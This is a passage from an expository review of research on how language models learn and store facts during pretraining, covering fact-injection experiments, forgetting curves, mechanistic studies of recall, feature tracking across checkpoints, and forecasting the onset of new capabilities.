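A grammatical rule applies to millions of sentences, so a model that learns it gets better at predicting many of them at once. Most facts help with far less text. A model that learns who wrote *Middlemarch* must still learn separately who wrote *Emma*, and either fact may come up only rarely. If any kind of capability builds up gradually over a whole training run, factual knowledge is the most likely one.

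### Injecting invented facts

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues added invented facts to the training text of OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the checkpoints and the exact order of the data. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by a politician called Zorgon. They then resumed OLMo's training from saved checkpoints and inserted the passages into the ordinary batches of about 4 million tokens. (Chang, Park and colleagues are a different team from Chang, Tu and Bergen, who recorded the million loss curves.)

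The researchers trained the model on 40 of the passages ten times each, in identical wording and 100 steps apart. They used another 40 on the same schedule but paraphrased them differently each time, and used the last 40 only once. After every step, they measured the log probability of the phrase missing from each test sentence, which is the negative of its loss. Some test sentences came straight from the passages, some were rewordings, and some required combining several statements.

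The log probability rose sharply within a few steps of each exposure, then fell until the next one. Part of each gain remained when the next exposure came, so the total grew. The first exposure produced the largest gain, and later ones added roughly equal amounts.

Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and about 1,000 steps after the last exposure the two were at a similar level. After training on paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the originals. A model with 7 billion weights gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion, but a checkpoint that had seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had seen 170 billion. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that longer training helps because it exposes the model to more facts more often, not because the model gets better at absorbing them.

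### How the gains fade

To measure forgetting, they calculated what share $R$ of the total gain remained $t$ steps after its peak. It followed

$$R(t) \approx a\,\log_{10}\frac{\tau}{t},$$

where $\tau$ is the step at which nothing remains. (The published figures fit base-10 logarithms.) In the 7-billion-weight model, $a$ was between 0.14 and 0.26, so each tenfold increase in elapsed time removed another 14–26% of the original gain.

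The gain falls in a straight line against the logarithm of time, so it reaches zero at a definite point. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a power law never reaches zero. They estimated that the gain would be gone after roughly 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the test and the checkpoint. From this they inferred a "learnability threshold", the longest interval at which a fact can recur and still be learned, however long training lasts.

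The threshold is extrapolated far beyond the data, because Chang and colleagues followed the forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens. In one typical case, the fitted line gives 85% remaining after 10 steps, 60% after 100, 35% after 1,000, and nothing after about 25,000. A power law through the first and third values would give 55% after 100 steps, which would be hard to tell apart from 60% in noisy data, but it would still leave 19% after 25,000. They warn that the real threshold may differ from their estimates.

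They also found that the gains disappeared much sooner, after about 2–9 billion tokens, when batches were a sixteenth of the size, and concluded that large batches protect facts from being forgotten. Much of the difference comes from measuring time in tokens rather than training steps. In the case above, the smaller batches shorten the time it takes the gain to reach zero 37-fold in tokens but only 2.3-fold in steps.

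### Whether repeated gains add up

A simpler rule shows how much depends on what survives between exposures. Suppose each exposure raises the log probability by $g$, and the model keeps a share $r$ of its accumulated gain until the next exposure. Just after the $n$-th exposure, the total is

$$S_n = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r},$$

which can never exceed $g/(1-r)$. The table shows the probability of the right answer if it starts at 1% and each exposure adds 0.5.

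| Exposures | Model keeps 90% between exposures | Model keeps 80% between exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 26% | 9.3% |
| 15 | 53% | 11% |
| 20 | 81% | 12% |

If the model loses 20% of its gain between exposures instead of 10%, the log probability can rise only half as far. The probability of the right answer then never exceeds about 12%, even after a thousand exposures. How often a fact appears can therefore determine whether the model ever learns it, as well as when. The rule fails as the probability nears certainty, where the gains must shrink. It also ignores that real forgetting slows over time, so old gains last longer than the rule predicts.

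### Facts learned and lost in Wikipedia

Facts recur at irregular intervals in ordinary text. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and other entities mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, including mentions such as "the team" or "he", and then trained 12 models on that text. This let them look up the training steps at which a question's subject and answer appeared together. How often the two appeared together predicted the models' accuracy better than the subject's popularity did.

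One study tested a model with 1 billion weights every 20,000 steps. It counted a fact as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right, and as forgotten if the answer changed from right to wrong. Both changes were more common for facts that appeared often in the training data. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, and learned 8% of those that appeared one to ten times. Some of the forgetting of frequent facts is expected, because the model knows more of them and can only forget facts it knows.

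How often facts appeared doesn't explain some other patterns. The model learned most facts during the last 20,000 steps, when the updates to its weights were smallest. It may have retained more of what it was trained on then, since Chang and colleagues found that OLMo forgot more slowly when its updates were smaller. The model learned the most about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, but the most about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000. Among facts that came up often, those it answered correctly had appeared slightly more often in text that named both entities explicitly, but Gottesman and colleagues haven't tested whether explicit names cause better learning.

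However, when a model gives the correct answer only slightly more probability than a wrong one, small changes during training can flip its answer between right and wrong. A false statement in the prompt, such as "France's capital is Rome", was also more likely to change the model's answer when the fact had flipped often, which suggests that the model had learned such facts weakly. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports similar reversals when researchers trained finished models further on new documents. Factual accuracy rose and then often fell again, even as the models' predictions kept improving on average.

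### A plateau before the first facts

Chang and colleagues started from models already trained on at least 170 billion tokens. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to see how a model begins to learn facts (*How do language models learn facts?*). The training data were biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. Every test used wordings the model hadn't seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by remembering sentences.

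The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Its loss then plateaued at the lowest level possible using only these frequencies. After this plateau, it gradually learned which attributes belonged to whom. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model developed attention patterns that connect a person's name to the attribute it has to predict. Without these patterns, when the model predicts the wrong employer, the training signal mostly reaches irrelevant words instead of the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training a new model with attention patterns taken from another model's checkpoints. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first model's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the attention heads were attending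 to words that show the type of attribute and ignoring the name.

This is good evidence that the missing attention patterns hold learning back. It doesn't rule out a second cause that the researchers also raise, which is that a model has to read several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. With more people, those biographies are further apart.

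Uneven data shortened the plateau. When some people appeared much more often than others, the model could develop its attention patterns on them and then use the same patterns for everyone else. But it learned the rarest people more slowly, and too much imbalance made it overfit to the most common ones. A model trained first on a small group and then on everyone ended up storing more knowledge than one trained on any of the fixed mixtures tested. Ordinary text is very uneven, so this kind of plateau may take up little of a real pretraining run.

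### Recall machinery and stored content

These experiments suggest a distinction between the machinery for recalling facts and the facts themselves. The machinery includes the attention heads that use a name to retrieve the requested attribute, while the model stores most of the facts in other layers. A model can use the same machinery for many facts, but it has to learn the facts more or less one by one. The machinery could therefore form within a short interval, while the model could learn most of its facts over the rest of the run. Studying only that interval would show how the model retrieves facts, but not how it learned most of them.

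The OLMo experiment is consistent with this account. If the gain per exposure doesn't improve between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, the mechanisms for learning facts had probably formed by the earlier checkpoint. The 1-billion-parameter model behaved erratically at that checkpoint, so smaller models may need more training to form them.

The evidence that the machinery forms suddenly is weaker. In the biography experiments, attention to names increased throughout the plateau, and when the data covered many people, the plateau could last for much of the training run. This development was not visible in the loss, much as progress was not visible in the test loss during grokking. Zucchet and colleagues only speculate that models trained on natural text go through similar transitions.

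*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separates the two in models that had already finished pretraining. One copy of a small Pythia model first learned some invented capitals as plain statements. Another copy learned the same capitals as statements, questions and three other formats. Both then trained on identical statements about new countries, and both could complete sentences like "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When the prompt was a list entry, "– Capital of X:", the first model never gave the right answer, while the second gave it 97.7% of the time.

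Four times as much training on the new facts didn't help the first model. But a model whose earlier training paired countries with the wrong capitals still answered 64% of the list prompts correctly, and one that had practised on currencies answered 90%. These models had therefore learned a way of answering that they could apply to facts they hadn't yet seen. This ability was also a matter of degree, since the model answered 38% of list prompts correctly when only 5% of the practice used other formats, and the figure rose steadily with more practice.

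Learning to use facts can have its own stages. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how models learn to compare entities, including OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights. It finds that the training data determine which phases occur and when.

### Facts that disappear and return

Later training can damage stored facts quickly. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that the new associations were corrupting the old ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

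Some of those facts may have survived. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues, including Zucchet, trained a model on two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers resembled those of the second group. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw those people again, and then slowly declined. At first, training on the new facts shifted the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which made it favour the wrong answers. Once the model had learned the new facts, this shared shift shrank and the old facts became accessible again. Only the slow decline afterwards came from the old facts being eroded.

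Recall recovered without any new exposure to the facts. A sudden rise or fall in recall may therefore reflect a change in the model's access to stored facts rather than a change in what it has stored.

### One fact or the whole stock

There is strong evidence that the number of facts a model knows grows gradually, but this would also happen if the model learned each fact instantly, at different times. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) makes a similar assumption in comparing models of different sizes, with a model recalling a fact once the signal for it passes a threshold. In this theory, the share of facts recalled still grows smoothly with model size.

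Lu and Zhang (2026) make a similar assumption in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, where they measured how recall depends on exposure. They mixed invented biographies into web text and varied how often each person appeared. Their small models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer. Recall climbed from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. These figures cover many facts together, so they don't show how sharply the model learned any one of them.

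The OLMo curves are averages over many test sentences, so their repeated gains could come from gradual learning of each fact or from one large jump per fact. Chang and colleagues could check this by reporting how the gains were distributed for individual facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on medical terms, hints that a model can partly know a fact. The model learned terms at up to 21% per epoch if it already had some latent knowledge of them, and at no more than 10% if it did not.

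Even if a model learns each fact through small gains, learning it needn't take the whole run. If the gains in OLMo simply add together, each gain fades along the logarithmic line above, and a fact recurs at short, even intervals, the fact would reach 80% of its ceiling after about 11,000 steps, or 46 billion tokens, regardless of how often it came up. That is 3% of a run of 1.5 trillion tokens, which is too slow to meet a criterion of 1%. A very common fact would get close to certainty sooner. This calculation is rough and is subject to the same doubts as the extrapolated forgetting curve.

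Larger models may also learn the same fact at different times for different question formats. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 simple facts, such as countries' capitals, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and a similar number for OLMo-3.1-32B. It tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If a model drew on a single stored fact, then once it could answer in one format, it should also have been able to answer in every other format it had generally mastered. In 48% of testable cases for the smaller model and 50% for the larger, this did not happen when expected. With a stricter threshold for knowing a fact, the larger model's figure fell to 34%, though fewer cases remained.

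Facts that first appeared in open formats, where the model has to produce the answer itself, usually carried over to the other formats, but transfer in the opposite direction was less reliable. Elhelo and colleagues dated each fact by the first checkpoint at which the right answer's average probability passed 60%, which doesn't show how quickly that probability rose. The probabilities they recorded at each checkpoint could show this, at least for changes that took more than about 1% of pretraining.

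## What mechanistic studies of factual recall have explained

Models accumulate facts throughout pretraining, so factual recall is a good test of whether researchers can explain gradually acquired knowledge as well as they explain abilities that appear suddenly, such as copying with induction heads. Several teams have described fairly well how a model retrieves a fact in response to a prompt, but they have had much less success explaining how its weights store facts.

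### Retrieving one fact

The prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" should make a model predict "basketball". In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) traced prompts of this kind through a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. (Nanda also led the study of modular addition.)

The model starts with a separate vector for each token. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone is enough to identify the player, so attention heads in the first two layers copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The next few feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then add stored facts about the person. After layer 6, a linear formula can identify the sport from the vector at "Jordan".

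The words "plays the sport of" specify which of these facts is needed to complete the prompt. Attention heads pass this information to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. In the middle and late layers, other heads at that position attend back to "Jordan" and carry the sport to the output. Zucchet and colleagues describe the same sequence for their biographies, with the last attention layer selecting the attribute that the sentence requires.

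According to Nanda and colleagues, however, the extracting heads retrieve an athlete's sport even when the prompt asks about something else. The model adds up the contributions of all its heads, so it can still answer correctly if other heads favour answers of the right kind.

### Looking for the place where a fact is stored

A feed-forward layer turns the vector $h$ at one position into

$$\mathrm{FF}(h)=\sum_i \sigma(k_i\cdot h)\,v_i,$$

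where $k_i$ contains the input weights of neuron $i$, $v_i$ contains its output weights, and $\sigma$ is close to zero for negative numbers. A neuron becomes active when $h$ resembles $k_i$, and it then adds a multiple of $v_i$ to the result. In 2021, Geva and colleagues interpreted such layers as key-value memories, with $k_i$ as the key that recognises a pattern and $v_i$ as the value that the layer retrieves. In the simplest case, one key would match Michael Jordan and its value would point towards basketball.

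In 2022, Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a particular fact. They ran a prompt normally and saved the model's internal states, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name so that the model could no longer answer. They repeated the noisy run while restoring one saved state at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Restoring the output of feed-forward layers in the middle of the model had a strong effect at the last token of the subject. Changing the weights of one such layer could make the model give a different answer, which suggested that the fact was stored there.

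*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) cast doubt on this by finding that the layer identified by causal tracing was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. Restoring a state shows that information about the answer passes through that point, but the weights that supplied it may lie in earlier layers. Successful edits don't show where a fact is stored either. In a comment on *Fact Finding*, Nanda argued that these edits insert a stronger fact that overrides the old one. A change in one layer can produce the new answer by cancelling a fact that remains intact in another.

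### An attempt to read the lookup table

Nanda and colleagues studied how the early feed-forward layers get from an athlete's name to a sport, using 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. For two-token names, they replaced the early part of the model with a much simpler version that added the vectors for the two tokens and passed the sum through five feed-forward layers. This reduced model still had about 50,000 neurons, and it gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

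Adding the vectors creates a problem. Suppose a neuron computed a score for each first name and surname and responded whenever their sum passed a threshold. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so both sums would have to pass it. But

$$(s_{\text{Michael}}+s_{\text{Jordan}})+(s_{\text{Tim}}+s_{\text{Duncan}})=(s_{\text{Michael}}+s_{\text{Duncan}})+(s_{\text{Tim}}+s_{\text{Jordan}}),$$

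so at least one of the swapped names, Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, would pass as well. The layers have to respond to the combination of names in some less direct way.

In the third post of the series, the Google DeepMind team tested two explanations. In the simpler one, each neuron recognises several full names and adds everything the model knows about them, and errors cancel because each person activates a different set of neurons. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team replaced the activity of each neuron in turn with its average and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts that were both years. The explanation also implies that the five layers work independently, but cutting the connections between them damaged recall.

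The other explanation is that the early layers scramble each name into a unique code, which the later layers look up. If so, the sport should be unreadable until the lookup begins. But a simple classifier could identify the sport from the raw names about half the time, compared with a third by guessing, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Early layers also responded more strongly to the names of known athletes than to unfamiliar combinations, so they already contained some information about which athletes existed. The team thought a weaker version of this explanation might be true, but found it very hard to confirm or refute.

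A few neurons did have a recognisable role. One was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete in about 89% of comparisons. Replacing its activity with the average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, equivalent to lowering a typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. The neuron therefore contributed to recall, but the model could usually answer correctly without it. It also responded to unrelated text, including the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links".

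The team largely gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work. They recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a useful representation, and studying how later layers use that representation. They acknowledged that if nobody understands the lookup, it is hard to verify that researchers have found every fact the black box supplies.

### Why facts resist a short description

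An induction head applies one rule to every pair of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but the rule fits in a sentence. No comparable rule gives an athlete's sport. If the three sports were equally common and names offered no clues, specifying the sports of 1,500 athletes would require about 2,400 bits of information.

A model can store more facts if many facts share the same neurons, an arrangement known as superposition, than if each neuron stands for one athlete. Changing one neuron then affects many facts slightly, and no single neuron accounts for any of them. With one neuron per athlete, researchers could label the neurons and check the entries one at a time, even in a long table.

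The failure of *Fact Finding* shouldn't be blamed on gradual learning. *Fact Finding* examined a finished model and didn't use its training history. The mechanism for modular addition formed gradually, yet Nanda's earlier team could reduce it to a short formula because addition follows a rule. *Fact Finding* also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of numbers. These networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia, even though the researchers knew all the training data.

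How easily researchers can reverse-engineer a mechanism therefore probably depends more on whether it follows a rule than on how quickly the model learned it. These factors are hard to separate because well-studied transitions usually involve rules, while factual knowledge mostly doesn't. Researchers could separate them by training a network to memorise arbitrary facts within a short interval and then trying to reverse-engineer the result. If it were as hard to interpret as Pythia's lookup, having a sudden transition to study would be less useful than the successful case studies suggest.

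### Explaining capacity instead

Another approach is to explain how much a model can store without telling a separate story about each fact. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) analyse a memory that consists of a single matrix. Suppose that each input $x$, such as a country, has a random vector $e_x$ with $d$ entries, and each answer $y$ has a random vector $u_y$, all of length 1. To store the correct answer $f(x)$ for every input, the memory adds up one term per fact:

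$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}\,e_x^{\top}.$$

To recall a fact, the memory multiplies $W$ by $e_x$ and picks the answer whose vector best matches the result. The fact's own term gives the right answer a score of 1. The other facts add noise, because random vectors are only nearly perpendicular. With $N$ facts, this noise is typically about $\sqrt{N}/d$.

If $d$ is 1,000, the matrix has a million weights. With 10,000 facts, the noise is about 0.1 and the best wrong answer usually scores around 0.4, so recall works. With 100,000 facts, the noise is about 0.32 and the best wrong answer usually scores higher than the right one. Every fact changes almost every weight, so no single weight contains a given fact, even when recall works.

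Nichani and colleagues proved that the number of facts such a memory can hold grows in proportion to its number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no other scheme can do much better. They also proved that a one-layer transformer could store facts in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights. In an experiment with 1,024 facts, small transformers could make up for fewer weights of one kind with more of the other. Models can therefore store the same facts in different places, which is another reason to be cautious about localisation.

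The theory also suggests why knowledge might build up gradually. With a simplified loss, one step of gradient descent on a fact adds another copy of that fact's term to the matrix. Each exposure would slightly raise the right answer's score, while training on other facts would add noise. This resembles the repeated gains and forgetting in the OLMo experiments, but nobody appears to have tested whether the same process causes them.

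A model can still plateau while it learns which parts of the prompt to use. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer learns to use the relation before the subject, provided there are many more subjects than relations. At that stage, if asked for the capital of France, it would name the capital of some country, but not necessarily France. Training on the biographies produced a similar plateau. When the frequencies of facts follow a power law, the lowest possible loss also falls as a power law in the size of the memory, as in the quantization model.

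These results hold for shallow networks whose token vectors are random. Even if real models work similarly, the theory doesn't identify which vectors a particular model uses for Michael Jordan and basketball. Researchers would need to find those vectors before they could check any individual fact.

### Following features through training

A finished model contains no record of when its parts formed, so some researchers track its features across checkpoints. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a name or a grammatical role. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations of many checkpoints with one shared list of features. It approximates the activations of checkpoint $\theta$ on input $x$ as

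$$\hat a^{\theta}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i^{\theta}+b^{\theta}.$$

The number $f_i(x)$ measures how active feature $i$ is on the input and is the same for every checkpoint. Each checkpoint has its own vector $w_i^\theta$ for the feature, and the vector's length measures how strongly the feature is present there. The training procedure keeps most $f_i(x)$ at zero, so only a few features describe each input.

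The researchers applied this to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, using 32 checkpoints. Some features existed in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at very different times. Many features changed direction drastically around step 1,000 and rotated more slowly afterwards.

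Some features formed gradually and others abruptly, but Ge and colleagues don't report the share of each. The late checkpoints they used are nearly 14,000 steps apart, almost a tenth of the run, so a feature that seems to appear between two of them may have taken thousands of steps to form. Their method also covers only one layer at a time, and a change in a feature's strength may not change the model's abilities by the same amount.

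In the larger model, previous-token features appeared at around steps 1,000–5,000, and induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that Pythia's induction heads begin to form at about step 390. If both are right, the basic copying mechanism may form quickly while the model keeps building more specific features around it for much of training.

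Much of the change in a model can also happen later in training, even when the rate of change is highest early on. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that features in two smaller Pythia models emerged, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. If both rates were constant, the first 1% would account for only about 29% of the change, because the rest of the run is 99 times longer. The early period may matter out of proportion to this share, since a persistent group of about 50 features was largely fixed by the end of that period. Removing these features together did far more damage than removing the same number of other features.

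A model's features can keep changing while its performance stays the same. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that more general features, such as detectors for nouns derived from verbs, replaced features for particular tokens after accuracy had levelled off. A researcher who compared only the checkpoints on either side of a jump in accuracy would miss this change.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a concept such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. They then measured how much of the loss gradient pointed along the directions the probes used, compared with random directions and a control task. This share usually peaked before the probe's accuracy rose fastest. For some concepts it rose again much later, which suggests that the loss can continue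 to shape a concept long after a probe can detect it.

One study tested 12 linguistic concepts on two Pythia models at 19 checkpoints, and the same approach might work for facts. But like the formula for dating breakthroughs, its method returns a date even when learning is slow. And a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

### How circuits for new facts develop

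In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) tracked factual recall itself while further training GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi models, with up to 1.3 billion weights, on biographies of invented people. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much each connection between components mattered for recalling the facts, then kept enough of the most important connections to preserve over 70% of the model's performance. The resulting circuits had between 8,000 and 50,000 connections, so they are much harder to describe than the two attention heads that work together to perform induction.

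The circuits became steadily more similar to their final form, and their importance became concentrated in fewer connections. Both trends slowed after seven epochs in the smallest model and after one in the two largest. Ou and colleagues call this turning point a phase shift from formation to optimisation. But a slowdown in a steady trend isn't a discrete transition, and they smoothed their performance curves over three epochs, which would blur any sudden change.

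In the smallest model, they also held each circuit's set of connections fixed and tracked its performance through training. All of these circuits improved only after the turning point, and those taken from after it ended up performing 54% better on average than those taken from before it. This is better evidence that something important changed, though not that it changed quickly.

Before the turning point, attention heads that move the answer to the output appeared in the middle and later layers. Afterwards, the arrangement of heads stayed fairly stable while the lower layers developed richer representations of the people. The model therefore seems to have learned how to extract the facts before it learned most of them. Ou and colleagues also think that recall of rare facts was poor because their representations were weak, rather than because the circuits could not retrieve them. But all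 these models had already learned to recall other facts, so the order might differ in training from scratch.

Different parts of the retrieval process can form at different speeds. In the models Zucchet and colleagues trained on biographies, attention heads that combine the tokens of a name developed within a few hundred steps, while attention from the attribute to the name increased throughout the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues caution that the heads' fast development may be specific to their data, where combining the name tokens also helps to predict which kind of sentence comes next.

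### Working without a sharp before and after

When a mechanism develops gradually, researchers can't find it by comparing two neighbouring checkpoints. The remaining methods cost more or answer narrower questions.

| Method | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Changing parts of a finished model | Which parts an answer depends on now | Says little about how they formed, and other parts may compensate |
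| Injecting invented facts | How known exposures change what the model recalls | Requires further training and covers few facts |
| Tracking features across checkpoints | When representations appear, strengthen or rotate | Requires a large extra network and closely spaced checkpoints |
| Tracing circuits across checkpoints | Which connections become important | Produces thousands of connections that still need explaining |

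Injected facts are the closest substitute for a natural transition, because researchers know exactly when the model saw each one. They can also train a second copy from the same checkpoint on the same ordinary text, but without the fact, and compare the two. This separates the effect of the fact from everything else the model was learning at the time, which comparing a model before and after a natural transition can't do.

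So far, the OLMo experiments have used injection mainly to measure what models recall. The same design could test the associative-memory account. If that account is right, each exposure should change the weights in a similar way, so that the subject's representation produces more of the answer's representation. Researchers could then remove that change and see whether the model loses the injected fact but keeps others about the same subject. If this worked for many facts, they would have a general explanation of how facts enter the weights, though they would still need a long list to say which facts a model knows.

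## Transitions as early warnings of new capabilities

An ability that develops gradually may be hard to reverse-engineer, but it is easier to predict. If a model's score on a test has risen from 30% to 35% to 40% over three checkpoints, developers can extend the trend. They can't do this for a sudden ability, because the score stays near the level of guessing until the change begins. If the ability is hazardous, a measurement inside the model that changed before the score did would be valuable, even if few abilities develop suddenly.

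Developers can get far less notice of when scores will start to rise than of how they will keep rising. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) forecast when scores would first rise above guessing, using models trained with at best about a quarter of the computing power needed to reach that point. They contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts of scores that had already begun to rise, which used models trained with a thousandth of the computing power of the model being forecast.

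### What a useful warning requires

A warning has to come early enough for someone to act on it. The method used to produce it should rarely miss the start of a new ability or raise a false alarm. Researchers also have to name the ability in advance, since otherwise almost any later improvement could count as a correct warning.

Most signals in a network don't precede anything important, so even a method with a low false-alarm rate can give more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose researchers monitor 1,000 signals, 10 of which precede a real onset. If their method detects 80% of those 10 and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest, it will give about eight correct warnings and ten false ones. If only one of the 1,000 signals precedes an onset, false warnings will outnumber correct ones by more than twelve to one on average.

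How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how serious a miss would be. Barez and colleagues describe 2023 research on forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular passage of its training text. A miss there means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm only means discarding a trial run that used little compute. The researchers therefore prioritised avoiding misses.

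Developers also want warnings about two different kinds of onset. Within a training run, they want to know whether the model will gain an ability in the next few thousand steps, so that they can pause training and test it. Between releases, they want to know whether a larger model will have an ability that their current models lack.

The progress measures for grokking and the attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues transplanted explain a transition only after it has happened. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts when induction heads will form, but its prediction is the same for every random seed.

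### Loss thresholds

The aggregate loss is the simplest candidate for a warning sign, because developers already record it and can often extrapolate it. In Du and colleagues' experiments, scores on both sets of exam questions and on mathematical word problems in English and Chinese began to rise when the loss fell to about 2.2. Scores followed the same curve against loss for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights. On eight other tests, of skills such as reading comprehension, scores improved smoothly from the start.

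A known threshold could warn of a new capability both within a training run and between model sizes, but researchers have to find the threshold first. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, none of which scored clearly above guessing on the four tests, so researchers could not have located the threshold from those models alone. They concluded that researchers can't predict such abilities just by extrapolating the scores of models with higher losses.

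A small error in the threshold can also cause a large error in the predicted date. Suppose that training can never reduce a model's loss below 1.7, and that the loss above 1.7 shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$, where $t$ is the amount of training. Lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.15 then takes 37% more training, and lowering it from 2.2 to 2.1 takes 95% more.

Later studies support part of the idea. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models of different sizes mostly acquired abilities at about the same loss, although the larger ones needed fewer training examples to reach it. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that Llama and Mamba, two quite different architectures, had similar losses on many later tasks when they had reached similar losses on the same training data. But the relation depended on the data, so a loss threshold of 2.2 for one collection of text may not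 apply to another.

The relation is also less dependable than those results suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18. On some of the other 28, scores were too noisy to show a trend, and on others they got worse, so not all 28 were sudden breakthroughs. For one question-answering task, measuring loss on web text instead of computer code changed which of two training datasets looked better.

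Models with the same loss on the same data can still differ in their abilities. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in the strength of their weight decay. Some had similar losses but performed differently on later tasks, and sometimes the model with the lower loss did worse.

Developers who want a forecast for a larger model must also predict its loss, which can be hard to do from small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the relation between size, data and loss using models with 4 to 34 million weights. The fitted curve was accurate when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each scale, but unreliable when they tried 16. They also note that models with the same loss can share abilities that are still hard to predict.

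### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Snell and colleagues looked for a signal that would change before the ordinary score does. They took models that still scored no better than chance on a task and fine-tuned them on examples of it. The fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher pretraining loss than the originals, and using more examples raised that loss further. From this trend, the researchers could estimate the loss at which improvement would begin with almost no examples, as with an ordinary model that sees only a few in its prompt.

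They described performance as a flat line followed by a slope:

$$\text{performance} = A\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big)+B,\qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which improvement begins. $B$ is the performance expected from guessing, and $A$ is the slope after onset. $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ describe how the onset shifts. The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights, then set $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt. They checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

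On all four tasks, the predicted loss at onset was within 0.1 of the true value. The researchers then left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could still forecast the onset successfully. They compared the computing power used to train the most capable model in the fit with that used to train the first model to show the ability.

| Task | Lead in training compute |
|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 4.3 times |
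| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 times |
| Grammatical judgements (CoLA) | 2.3 times |
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 times |

These leads make the forecasts look somewhat better than they are. On the word problems, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and Snell and colleagues counted from the earlier success. Their criterion also allows a large error in training time. On the made-up loss curve above, missing the onset by 0.1 in loss would put the forecast off by nearly a factor of two in training time, about as much as the lead on CommonsenseQA.

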